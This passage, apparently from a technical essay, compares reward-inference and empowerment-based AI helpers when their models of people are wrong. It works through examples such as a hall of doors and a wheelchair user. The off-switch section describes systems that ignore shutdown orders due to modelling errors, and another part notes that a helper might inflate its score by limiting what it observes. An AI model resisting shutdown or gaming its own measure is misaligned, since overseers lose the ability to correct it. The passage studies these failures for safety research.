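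The proof relies on different reward functions that produce the same behavior. For example, someone's reward function could be changed to add a bonus of 980 for entering the kitchen and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the person's discount factor is 0.98, the penalty is equivalent to 980 at the moment of entering, so the two cancel and the person's behavior doesn't change. A learner that assumes 0.98 therefore can't tell whether this pair belongs in the reward function. If the person's real factor is 0.99, the penalty is equivalent to 990, so the pair reduces the value of entering the kitchen by 10, which outweighs a kitchen worth 1. If the gap between the assumed and real discount factors is ten times smaller, a bonus and penalty ten times larger have the same effect.

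Another theorem in the 2024 paper covers any small change in behavior. It shows that nearly opposite reward functions can produce nearly identical behavior, under the Boltzmann model and any other model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward. In the two-door hall, someone who values the kitchen 0.01 more than the study steps toward it 50.3% of the time, and someone who values the study 0.01 more does so 49.7% of the time. Their rankings are exact opposites, yet a habit that shifts behavior by about half a percentage point can make the learner mistake one person for the other. But these two people hardly care where they end up, and the mistake leaves them only 0.01 worse off. The theorem's measure of distance between reward functions ignores how much is at stake, so the theorem sounds worse than it is in this case.

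So Hong and colleagues conclude that reward inference is stable, while Skalse and Abate conclude that it is "highly sensitive to misspecification." The proofs don't contradict each other, because Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards with a single best fit and average over datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst case. In the grid experiments only the value of the goal was unknown, so the inferred reward could not include a bonus of 980 and a charge of 1,000.

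Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limits and warn that anyone who relies on their bound where it doesn't apply risks "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it." Skalse and Abate concede that restricting the allowed reward functions might weaken their results, as long as the person's true one is still included. So which account fits a real helper depends largely on how many kinds of reward its designers let it consider.

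### From a wrong reward to a bad outcome

The theorems on both sides are about the inferred reward function. They don't show how much worse off the person is when a helper acts on it, which is what the premise is about.

Distance between parameters is a poor measure of harm. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing what the helper should do, while flipping the sign of a very small reward reverses what the helper should do but barely moves them. Hong and colleagues say they bounded the distance anyway because inferred rewards are meant to be used in new situations, and some situations amplify small disagreements, so no bound on performance holds unless one knows where the helper will work.

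The helper's own abilities can amplify a small error in the reward it infers. Suppose it believes that the person gains 0.01 from each object it tidies away, when they actually lose 0.01. The parameter is off by 0.02. The person loses 0.1 if the helper can move ten objects, and 100 if it can move ten thousand. The loss grows with the number of objects the helper can move, which explains the words "without limit" in the premise.

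Optimization also pushes a system toward outputs where the inferred reward is wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious feature that their ratings favored. Training a system on this mixture pushes it toward outputs that score high on the spurious feature. In one worked example, training lowers the share of outputs people would accept, even though the learned reward looked like a good predictor beforehand.

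Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, measured the harm to outcomes when a helper is wrong about which options a person had. In the opening example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

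For the experiments they used four 20-by-20 grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their own list of options, and the robot interpreted the route using a different list. The researchers then compared how well the robot did with the wrong list and with the right one. They sorted the mistakes into five classes by how the two lists overlapped and which of them held the best route. These are the losses for three of the classes, where a negative number means that the wrong list helped:

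| How the robot's list was wrong | Average loss | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each list has routes the other lacks, and the best route is on both | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| The robot's list has everything on the person's list, plus the best route | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Each list has routes the other lacks, and the best route is only on the robot's | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The worst result is more than ten times as large as the worst in the neighboring classes. It occurs when the person knows only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava, but every other route on the robot's list is shorter and crosses less lava. The person then seems to have picked the worst route available, so the robot infers that they prefer longer routes with more lava, which is the opposite of the truth, and plans for that preference.

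But results like this were rare. The median loss was zero in all five classes, because the wrong list usually didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to change its plan. If the average of 2.06 covers the 24 runs in that class, the worst run accounts for about half of it.

A robot can also be wrong without being confident. In two of the five classes, mistakes tended to make the robot less sure than it should have been. In a separate test with a more lifelike bias, the simulated person only considered routes that ended at the goal. The robot's beliefs were badly wrong and its plan had a loss of 0.67, but it was less certain than it would have been with the right list. A helper that hesitates when it is unsure might have avoided some of that loss. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options rather than few, since that makes the worst class less likely. But they drew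 most of the lists at random, so the experiments don't show how often real people fall into each class.

### How far the second premise holds

The premise is right about what can happen. A wrong model can produce near-certainty about the wrong goal, more data can make this worse, and a capable helper can turn a small error in the reward into a large loss. There is much less evidence that this usually happens. In *Human irrationality*, assuming the wrong kind of bias often did damage the inference, but those are errors of belief. When Freedman and colleagues measured what the person lost, the loss was typically zero, with disasters in a few extreme cases. All of these tests involve at most a handful of unknown numbers, so they provide little evidence about a helper that considers a very wide range of possible wants.

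Designers also can't easily tell in advance which case they are in. Log-concavity depends on how the person would act if they wanted other things. Calculating the divergence between the person and the model requires knowing what the person wants, which is what the helper was supposed to find out. Hong and colleagues could calculate it for their ten players because they knew the goal was to land on the pad. The designers of the helper in the hall could ask people afterwards which room they had wanted. Designers have no such check for wants that people can't easily put into words, which are the wants for which reward inference is most appealing.

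## Whether reward inference can also fail mildly

The reward-inference helper in the hall takes its list of goals and its model of the person for granted, acts on its best guess, and never asks. Reward inference doesn't require any of this, and researchers have built more careful versions.

### When no hypothesis fits

A robot arm might be carrying a cup to a table when a person pushes it sideways because it is too close to her. The robot's reward function has a weight for distance to the table but none for distance to people. Her push also lowers the arm a little, so an ordinary reward learner infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

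Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot that first checks whether the push makes sense. It calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, she was probably correcting something else. The robot estimates her rationality as

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

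where $u$ is her push, $u^*$ is the weakest sufficient push, and $k$ is the number of dimensions a push can have. Suppose there are two, down and sideways, and only the downward part affects the distance to the table. A push of 1 down and 3 sideways has a squared effort of 10 where 1 would have been enough, so $\hat\beta$ is about 0.11. For a push of 1 down and 0.1 sideways, it is 100. The robot turns this number into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows about, and learns less when that probability is low.

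Bobu and colleagues calibrated the conversion on recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. They then had 12 people correct the arm during household tasks. When the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct, the new method kept it significantly closer to the desired motion than ordinary learning did. When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants noticed less unintended learning but didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task. The method kept the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it didn't teach the robot what people wanted. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations, where it has the same limit.

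Learning nothing is a milder failure than learning something false. But the check works only if the person's behavior looks inefficient under every hypothesis the robot has. The person fetching a coat walks straight toward the kitchen, as someone who wanted the kitchen would, so this robot would treat those steps as fully reliable evidence of the person's goal.

### Planning for more than one reward

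Another repair changes what the helper does with its beliefs. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a mobile robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt to grass. She has only thought about maps without lava, so her function has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

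Their robot treats the written function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she chose a function that leads to good behavior on the maps she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*}\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the weights she wrote and $w^*$ is the weights she really holds. The path $\xi$ is one a robot following $\tilde w$ would take on her maps, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as the number of grass squares. The formula applies the Boltzmann model to writing a reward function. Since her maps have no lava, her choice is equally likely under every possible weight on lava, and the robot stays uncertain about that weight.

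That uncertainty doesn't protect the robot if it averages over the possible rewards. If a lava square might be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, its average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of reward functions from its beliefs and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. Lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

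In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It could do so even with no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labeled lava as target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot faced a harder inference problem, because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw measurements as its reward function to match behavior based on the classifier's labels.

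The method works only if the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates, and the designer's mistakes are roughly of the random kind that the model assumes. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the robot will choose an option that scores zero under every candidate unless another option scores above zero under all of them. The robot would also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, along with bad ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces the uncertainty by asking the designer to compare reward functions, and reports substantially better results in test environments.

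In the hall, worst-case planning can make a reward-inference helper act much like an empowerment helper. Suppose the helper draws 1,000 guesses from its beliefs after two steps toward the kitchen. Each of the other rooms has a probability of about 1.7%, so all four rooms almost certainly appear among the guesses. Locking any door would guarantee failure under at least one guess, so the helper leaves all four open.

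After six steps, each of the other rooms has a probability of about six in a million. There is a 98% chance that all 1,000 guesses are the kitchen, in which case the helper locks the other three doors. Worst-case planning protects the person only against possibilities the helper still considers, and a wrong model can rule out the correct possibility.

### Deferring to the person

A helper can also let the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give the person a chance to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the person misjudges it with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $2p-1$ on average, while waiting is worth $p-e$. So waiting is better than acting only if

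$$p < 1-e$$

The robot defers to the person as long as it trusts their judgment more than its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's choice for any beliefs it may hold and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that a system will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

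The main objection is that a wrong model can remove this uncertainty. After two steps, the helper in the hall is 95% sure of the kitchen. If it thinks people err 10% of the time, it has no reason to wait. The person may also be unable to correct it by speaking up. Suppose they take a third step toward the coat and then say "the study," and the helper assumes that people name the wrong room 10% of the time. It still gives the kitchen a probability of 93%. It estimates that opening both doors would give the person only an 88% chance of success, so it locks the study.

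Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns from a person's orders and then decides whether to follow them. If its model is right, the ideal robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistakes. It becomes less obedient as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are best. But in simulations where the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the person, it could do worse than a robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient and did no lasting harm, so Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features rather than too few.

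They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether any set of weights would make that order the best choice. Suppose it rates three café tables only by light and quiet. One is dark and noisy, one is bright and quiet, and the third is halfway between them on both. No weights make the third table the single best choice, so if the person orders it, the robot is probably missing a feature, such as the view. If this happens often, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. With a trial of ten orders, the test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were. The test relies on a maximum-likelihood learner, and Milli and colleagues didn't know of a similarly simple one for the ideal Bayesian learner.

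*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a system can pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose the system's model treats a good action and a bad action as the same action. It sees the person choose "that action" every time, predicts this perfectly, and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the system never shuts down.

Carey's other examples show that being uncertain about some things doesn't guarantee deference. In one game, an action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error in its code, which turns the −50 into +54. The faulty system may be unsure which case it is in, but it values the action above the alternative in both, so no order can change its choice. It also ignores an instruction to shut down, which it values at 0. The theorems that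 favor deference don't cover this system because they assume that its beliefs about the reward are correct. A hard-wired shutdown command fixes the problem in this game, but not in a version where the system can avoid the states in which the command works.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible reward functions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than $10^{400}$. In this game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

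In a study with 16 people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When it built something wrong and the person broke one or two of the blocks, it learned from the correction and removed the other wrong ones.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested assistants that learn from a poor model of people. They trained assistants with eight human models and paired each assistant with all eight. Two of the models chose actions purely to maximize reward, and one of these was approximately Boltzmann-rational. Both built about 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real people built 42%. The assistants trained with these two models performed worst. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation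 of recorded human play. The recordings came from only five people over 18 sessions, so designers who can record the task may not need much data to build a better model of people.

This result is encouraging for reward inference, but it provides little evidence about severe failures. A misplaced block lowers the score by only one point, and the person can break it. The study reports averages, and only the assistant trained with one of the better human models worked with real people. The assistant also averages reward over the goals to which it assigns some probability, without the extra caution of *Inverse Reward Design*. That is reasonable when people can undo its mistakes, as they can with blocks, but not when it could close a lock that nobody can reopen.

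With an older training method, the assistant failed more mildly, but in a less useful way. Most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

### Switching to empowerment

Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid for cases like the misplaced block in their grid. The helper infers the person's goal while that works, and switches to maximizing empowerment when inference stalls. It would then move the block, because the person can reach more places with the block out of the way.

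They did not specify what would trigger the switch. The helper would have to tell whether the person has stopped because they are stuck or because they have arrived or are resting. Lasting uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of trouble. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that how sure a helper becomes can be limited when one action is best for two goals. Suppose stepping left is the only best move for someone who wants the kitchen, while someone who wants the study could equally well step left or forward. If the helper starts from even odds, one step left raises the kitchen's probability only to two thirds, even if the person never makes mistakes. A helper that switched whenever it was unsure would give up on inference here for no good reason.

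High confidence doesn't show that the helper has succeeded either. In the coat-fetcher example, the helper locks the doors before anything has stalled, so a switch can help only if the doors can still be unlocked.

If helpers that infer rewards can also fail mildly, improving their inference might work as well as switching to empowerment. Suppose the helper assumes that a person stands still 10% of the time when the door they want is open and 90% of the time when it is locked. Each pause then divides the odds that the person wants the kitchen by nine. Two pauses lower that probability from 95% to 18%, which gives the helper good reason to reopen the other doors. This requires a sensible model of waiting, which the helper in the grid didn't have.

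### A fair opponent for empowerment

The goal-inference helper in Du and colleagues' grid updated its probabilities for a list of goals and acted on them. It had no check for a missing goal and could not ask the person anything. Its failures therefore don't show that a more careful reward learner would lose to an empowerment helper. In the hall, the chances of reaching the right room depend heavily on which kind of learner one chooses:

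| Helper | Person wants the kitchen | Person wants the study but is fetching a coat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on its best guess after two steps | 100% | 0% |
| Plans for the worst of 1,000 guesses after two steps | 71% | 71% |
| Plans for the worst of 1,000 guesses after six steps | almost 100% | under 1% |
| Asks at the start and opens only the named room, if people name the right one 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
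| Maximizes empowerment | 71% | 71% |

A fair comparison would let both helpers ask questions, measure how much caution reduces performance when the model is right, and put errors into both models. For example, a reward learner's list of goals might omit the workshop, while an empowerment helper's state description might include the workshop's lighting panel. The test should also run long enough for the reward learner to become confident, since after two steps worst-case planning looks just as safe as empowerment.

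## What errors in an empowerment estimate do

The third premise is that a helper with a wrong empowerment estimate still leaves the person many options. If the helper distinguishes the right outcomes and looks far enough ahead, and only its estimate is wrong, the harm depends partly on how it computes that estimate, because some available methods overestimate empowerment and others underestimate it.

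### Counting where random actions lead

When each action has only one possible result, the helper can estimate empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) introduced this shortcut for an agent that has 12 possible actions per turn and looks 15 turns ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences, far too many to try. Du and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences in their grid and counted the distinct positions of the person and the blocks.

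If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then $m$ samples find that state with probability $1-(1-p(s))^m$. The expected number of states found is roughly

$$\sum_s \big[\,1-(1-p(s))^m\,\big]$$

An agent that can reach ten end states has 3.32 bits of empowerment. If the states are equally likely, 100 samples find practically all of them. If one has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, 100 samples find about 6.7 of them on average, and the estimate drops to about 2.7 bits even though the agent can still reach all ten.

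*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes a worse case, in which many places lie beyond a bridge that the agent can cross only with a few exact moves. Suppose the agent has 12 moves to choose from at each step, and its first three must all be the right ones to cross. Only one random sequence in 1,728 gets across, so 1,000 samples have a 56% chance of missing everything on the far side. The paper's remedy is to sample more sequences that begin with moves that have already led somewhere new.

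*Changing the Environment* points out that an agent may not notice when something cuts off a place it could reach only by a few specific sequences of actions. The paper counts this partly as an advantage, because the agent comes to prefer places it can reach by several routes, and access to those places is harder to lose. This is less desirable in an assistant. If a wheelchair user's only way into the workshop is a ramp with two tight turns, a helper could park a trolley on the ramp and see no change in its estimate of the user's empowerment.

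Counting instead overestimates empowerment when results are partly random. Suppose the hall has a revolving floor that sends the person through one of the four doors by chance. The samples reach four rooms, so the count gives 2 bits, but the person's empowerment is zero because they have no control over which room they reach. Exact algorithms can separate control from noise, but they must consider every action sequence, which quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows.

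### Measuring how far the end states spread

In a continuous space, almost every simulated sequence of actions ends in a slightly different state, so counting distinct end states is useless. For their study with real users, Du and colleagues therefore simulated random actions and used the variance of the end states in place of empowerment.

*A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) shows what this variance contains when the noise is Gaussian and the end state responds linearly to the actions. One part comes from the actions and the other is noise. In one dimension, with $c$ for the controlled variance and $n$ for the noise, empowerment is

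$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{c+n}{n}$$

where $c$ is the most variance the actions can produce. The proxy measures only the total, $c+n$. If the noise is the same everywhere, a larger total also means more empowerment, so the proxy ranks situations correctly. Du and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that the noise is weak compared with the effect of the actions.

The ranking can fail where the noise is uneven. On a dry floor, a wheelchair user might have a controlled variance of 15 and a noise variance of 1, for a total variance of 16 and an empowerment of 2 bits. If a spill raises the noise variance to 5, the total rises to 20 but empowerment falls to 1 bit. A helper that maximizes total variance would therefore leave the spill there.

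Variance also depends on distance, which empowerment ignores. Suppose the four doors are at 0, 4, 6 and 10 meters along a corridor. If the simulated walks end equally often at each open door, their variance is 13. Locking the two middle doors raises it to 25, although the person's empowerment falls from two bits to one. More samples would not correct this, because they would only make the variance estimate more precise. Du and colleagues call their measure a coarse proxy and leave a rigorous study of it to later work.

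### Learning to match actions with futures

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* needs no simulator. The helper records a state, the person's action, and a state some random number of steps later. It then trains two neural networks to pick the true later state out of a batch that also contains later states from other records. Both networks receive the earlier state and the helper's action, but only one also receives the person's action. That network has an advantage if the person's action affects the later state.

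Each network gives every candidate a score. After successful training, the score is the logarithm of how much more likely the candidate is in this situation than it is in general, plus a constant. Subtracting one network's score from the other's gives

$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a)}{P(s^+\mid s)} + \text{constant}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is the later state. Suppose the person goes to each room equally often and has just stepped toward the kitchen, with no chance of a wrong turn. The kitchen's probability is 1 given the step and one quarter without it, and the logarithm of that ratio is 2 bits. The average over everything the person does is the mutual information. The helper uses the score difference as a reward and learns by trial and error to make it large.

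This works only if the constant is the same in every situation. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of training determines the ratio only up to a factor that can differ from one situation to another. Such a factor could make a locked hall look better than an open one. Myers and colleagues train their networks in both directions, so the networks must also pick the right action for a given future. If the networks do both tasks perfectly, the factor is the same in every situation. Networks trained on limited data fall short of that, especially in situations that are rare in the records.

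Ryu and colleagues also warn against using the training objective to estimate mutual information. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates in a batch, and it stays below the true information for any finite batch. In the open hall, with batches of four, even a perfect network would give an estimate of 1.32 bits when the true value is 2, because some of the candidates treated as wrong are also the kitchen. With one room blocked, the estimate would be 1.13 bits when the true value is 1.58. The difference between the two settings shrinks by about half, so a smaller error can hide it. Myers and colleagues avoid this limit by using the scores directly, but a score difference can also overstate the true value.

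For coding assistants, Ellis and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the programmer's empowerment. The bound is the uncertainty about the programmer's next piece of text, since the text can't carry more information about the future than that. They estimate the uncertainty from a single sample, as the negative log of the probability a language model assigned to what the programmer typed. If a programmer types the obvious line 95% of the time and one particular alternative otherwise, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits. One sample gives 0.07 bits nineteen times out of twenty and 4.3 bits the other time, so the estimate is usually too low to show that the programmer had a choice.

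### Why samples cannot vouch for large values

Someone who wants assurance that the person has kept plenty of options might ask for a guaranteed minimum. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that samples alone can't provide a large one. Take any method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound on mutual information, and suppose the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With 50 samples or more, whatever the true value, the method reports at most

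$$2\ln N + 5$$

with a probability of at least 96%. The formula is in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. For 1,000 samples the limit is about 27 bits, and for a million it is about 47.

The proof relies on how rarely samples repeat. A thousand draws from a hundred million equally likely outcomes will almost certainly all be different, and so will a thousand draws from a vastly larger set, so the method can't distinguish the two sets. Because its estimate must be correct for the smaller set, which contains 26.6 bits, the estimate can't exceed 26.6 bits for either one.

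This doesn't matter in the hall, where there are at most 2 bits to certify. But a person with a panel of 100 independent switches has 100 bits of empowerment, and certifying that would take at least 90 trillion samples. The theorem applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution, so a helper that knows how the panel is wired could count the switches instead. The theorem also limits only guarantees. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee and present evidence that it can measure large values reasonably well. The helper's choice depends only on which of two settings is better, and the theorem doesn't rule out finding that out.

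### When the error is small everywhere

Multiplying every empowerment estimate by the same positive number doesn't change the helper's decisions. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't either, if the helper sums the estimates over the same number of steps whatever it does. The constant matters if the helper can influence when the sum ends. For example, if the sum ends when the person leaves the hall, an extra 0.1 bits per step rewards the helper for keeping them there.

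For errors that vary, there is a general bound. Let $G(\pi)$ be the discounted total of true empowerment when the helper behaves in the way $\pi$, and let $\hat G(\pi)$ be the total by its own estimate. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ at any step. The two totals then differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for any behavior, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\pi^*$ is the truly best behavior and $\hat\pi$ is the one that looks best to the helper, then

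$$G(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat G(\hat\pi)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;\hat G(\pi^*)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;G(\pi^*)-\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated total. With an error of 0.1 bits and $\gamma = 0.9$, the helper loses at most 2 bits, out of the 20 that a permanently open four-room hall would provide.

The loss in bits grows at most in proportion to the error, which is a kind of graceful degradation. But *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves the same inequality for any two reward functions, not only for empowerment, so a reward-inference helper whose reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere has the same guarantee. Its guarantee is arguably better, because its loss is measured in terms of what the person wants, whereas a loss in bits still has to be translated into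 effects on the person.

An advocate of empowerment could reply that $\varepsilon$ is easier to keep small when estimating empowerment than when inferring rewards. A helper can find out whether a door opens by trying it, but it can't test a guess about someone's wants in the same way. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how often and how far the helper errs, not how much harm a given error does.

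The condition that the error is small everywhere is hard to meet, because a helper that maximizes an estimate tends to choose options it overestimates. Suppose one arrangement of the furniture leaves four rooms within reach and another cuts one off, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 0.25 bits. The helper picks the worse arrangement 12% of the time. If 1,000 arrangements each cut off one room, it picks one of those 93% of the time, because the largest overestimate among them is about 0.8 bits. The estimates are as accurate on average as before, but the helper has more errors to choose from. A more capable helper would have even more, because it can consider more arrangements.

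A learned estimator can also err because the arrangement it rates highest may be unlike anything in the records. Myers and colleagues keep retraining their networks on what happens as the helper acts, which can correct an overestimate, but only after the person has been affected. They also warn that a helper might raise its score by limiting what it observes, without helping anyone.

### One blocked room

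An underestimate of half a bit was enough to make the helper in the hall lock one of the four doors. Two errors of a quarter bit in opposite directions have the same effect if the helper scores the open hall at 1.75 bits instead of 2 and the hall with one room blocked at 1.835 instead of 1.585. Locking the door reduces empowerment by 0.415 bits, which is within the 0.5 that the bound allows for a single choice, but a person who wanted that room can no longer enter it.

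Ordinary sampling error can lead the helper to block a room. With eight random walks for each setting, the helper misses a room in the open hall more than a third of the time. It then usually counts three rooms in both settings, and if it breaks ties at random, it blocks a room about 18% of the time overall. With thirty walks, it blocks a room less than one time in a thousand, so a few more walks are enough here. It would need many more if one of the rooms lay at the end of a difficult ramp.

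As the number of rooms grows, blocking one of them costs fewer bits, and a smaller error is enough to cause it:

| Rooms | Empowerment with all open | Loss from blocking one | Opposite errors that reverse the ranking | People who wanted that room, if wants are evenly spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | above 0.5 bits | 50% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.415 bits | above 0.21 bits | 25% |
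| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.0145 bits | above 0.007 bits | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.0014 bits | above 0.0007 bits | 0.1% |

With 100 rooms, a helper whose empowerment estimates are accurate to a hundredth of a bit can't be relied on to keep any particular room open. Blocking half the rooms lowers empowerment by only one bit, the same as blocking one room out of two.

The figures partly support the third premise. If people's wants are evenly spread, the share of people harmed by a single blocked room shrinks along with the loss in bits. In the four-room hall, the empowerment helper's mistake harms one person in four, while a reward-inference helper that settles on a room at random and locks the rest harms three in four. But the people harmed by the empowerment helper are no better off than those harmed by the other. If wants are not evenly spread, the empowerment helper's advantage can disappear.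 For example, it might block the bathroom, which everyone needs, because the loss is 0.0145 bits, the same as for any other room.

### An average-case link to reward

Theorem 3.1 in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is an inequality between effective empowerment and average reward. It is the closest this literature comes to guaranteeing that empowerment, measured in bits, helps people get what they want. The average is over reward functions that divide a fixed amount of reward among the states, with every division equally likely. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, meaning that the person and the helper can behave in some way that gives each state a chance of occurring.

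The theorem requires a long horizon. Far enough ahead, where the person ends up no longer depends on the action they take now, only on how they and the helper generally behave. The action can then carry information about the distant future only by revealing what the person wants, since their wants shape their habits. The proof therefore uses the information an action carries about the reward function as an upper bound on the information it carries about the future. At that horizon, effective empowerment measures how clearly people's actions reveal what they want. If the person's reward function were already known, effective empowerment would be close to zero, even if they could reach many rooms.

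The next step in the proof limits how much a person who chooses partly at random can reveal about their reward function, and the limit depends on the square of their average reward. This step looks faulty. Suppose there are two actions and two equally likely reward functions, and each action is worth 1 under one of them and 0 under the other. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 0.1$, their action carries about 0.0012 natural units of information about the reward function, but the proof's limit is 0.0004. In this example, the information can't exceed $\beta$ times the amount by which the person does better than random choice. So information and average reward are probably still linked, though not necessarily in the form stated.

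The assumption about reachable states matters more for whether the helper fails mildly. The proof assumes that the distant future doesn't depend on the present state or the present action. This can't be true if the helper can close a lock that nobody can reopen, because which rooms people can reach next year then depends on what the helper does today. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that a person can't recover from.

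Even a flawless empowerment estimate would constrain only the average success rate. Suppose 100 people in a building each want to reach a different room. A helper that gives everyone a 99% chance of reaching their room has the same average success rate as one that always gets 99 people to their rooms and permanently locks out the hundredth.

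## Wrong assumptions about the person, the state description and the horizon

The designers of an empowerment helper must specify in advance what the person can do, which differences between outcomes count, and how far ahead the helper looks. A wrong choice on any of these is a misspecification.

### Stairs and a wheelchair

Suppose a hall has two exits, a level corridor to three rooms and a stairway down to four. The helper can keep only one open, and the corridor is open now. The person uses a wheelchair, but the helper assumes that people can enter any free space, as the helper in Du and colleagues' grid did. It scores the stairway at $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits and the corridor at $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, so it closes the corridor and opens the stairway, leaving the person unable to reach any room.

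The helper's calculation would be correct for someone who can climb stairs. The bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss still holds, but it is too loose to protect this person, because $\varepsilon$ is 2 bits and they had only 1.58 bits to lose. One wrong assumption about the person is enough to make them lose access to everything they could reach, which leaves them worse off than with no helper.

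Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, acknowledge that protecting a human's empowerment is difficult because the robot has to recognize the human and know what actions they can take and how they perceive the world. Salge and Polani argue that even a rough model of these things would be useful in many situations once built.

The best reply to the stairs example is that a helper can learn what someone can do by watching them. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) built a helper that keeps a table of how often each state follows another and uses it to estimate how many states the other agent can reach. If the person in the wheelchair has never gone downstairs, the table has no downstairs rooms, so the helper leaves the corridor open.

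But the table also omits whatever the person has had no chance to do. If a bedroom on the level corridor has been locked since the helper arrived, the table has no record of anyone going in, so the helper sees no gain from unlocking it unless it happens to try. The table doesn't show why a person never goes downstairs, either. They may be unable to, or they may not want anything there. Reward inference has the same trouble separating wants from abilities. An empowerment helper could ask, though, and a question about stairs is easier to answer than one about everything a person might want.

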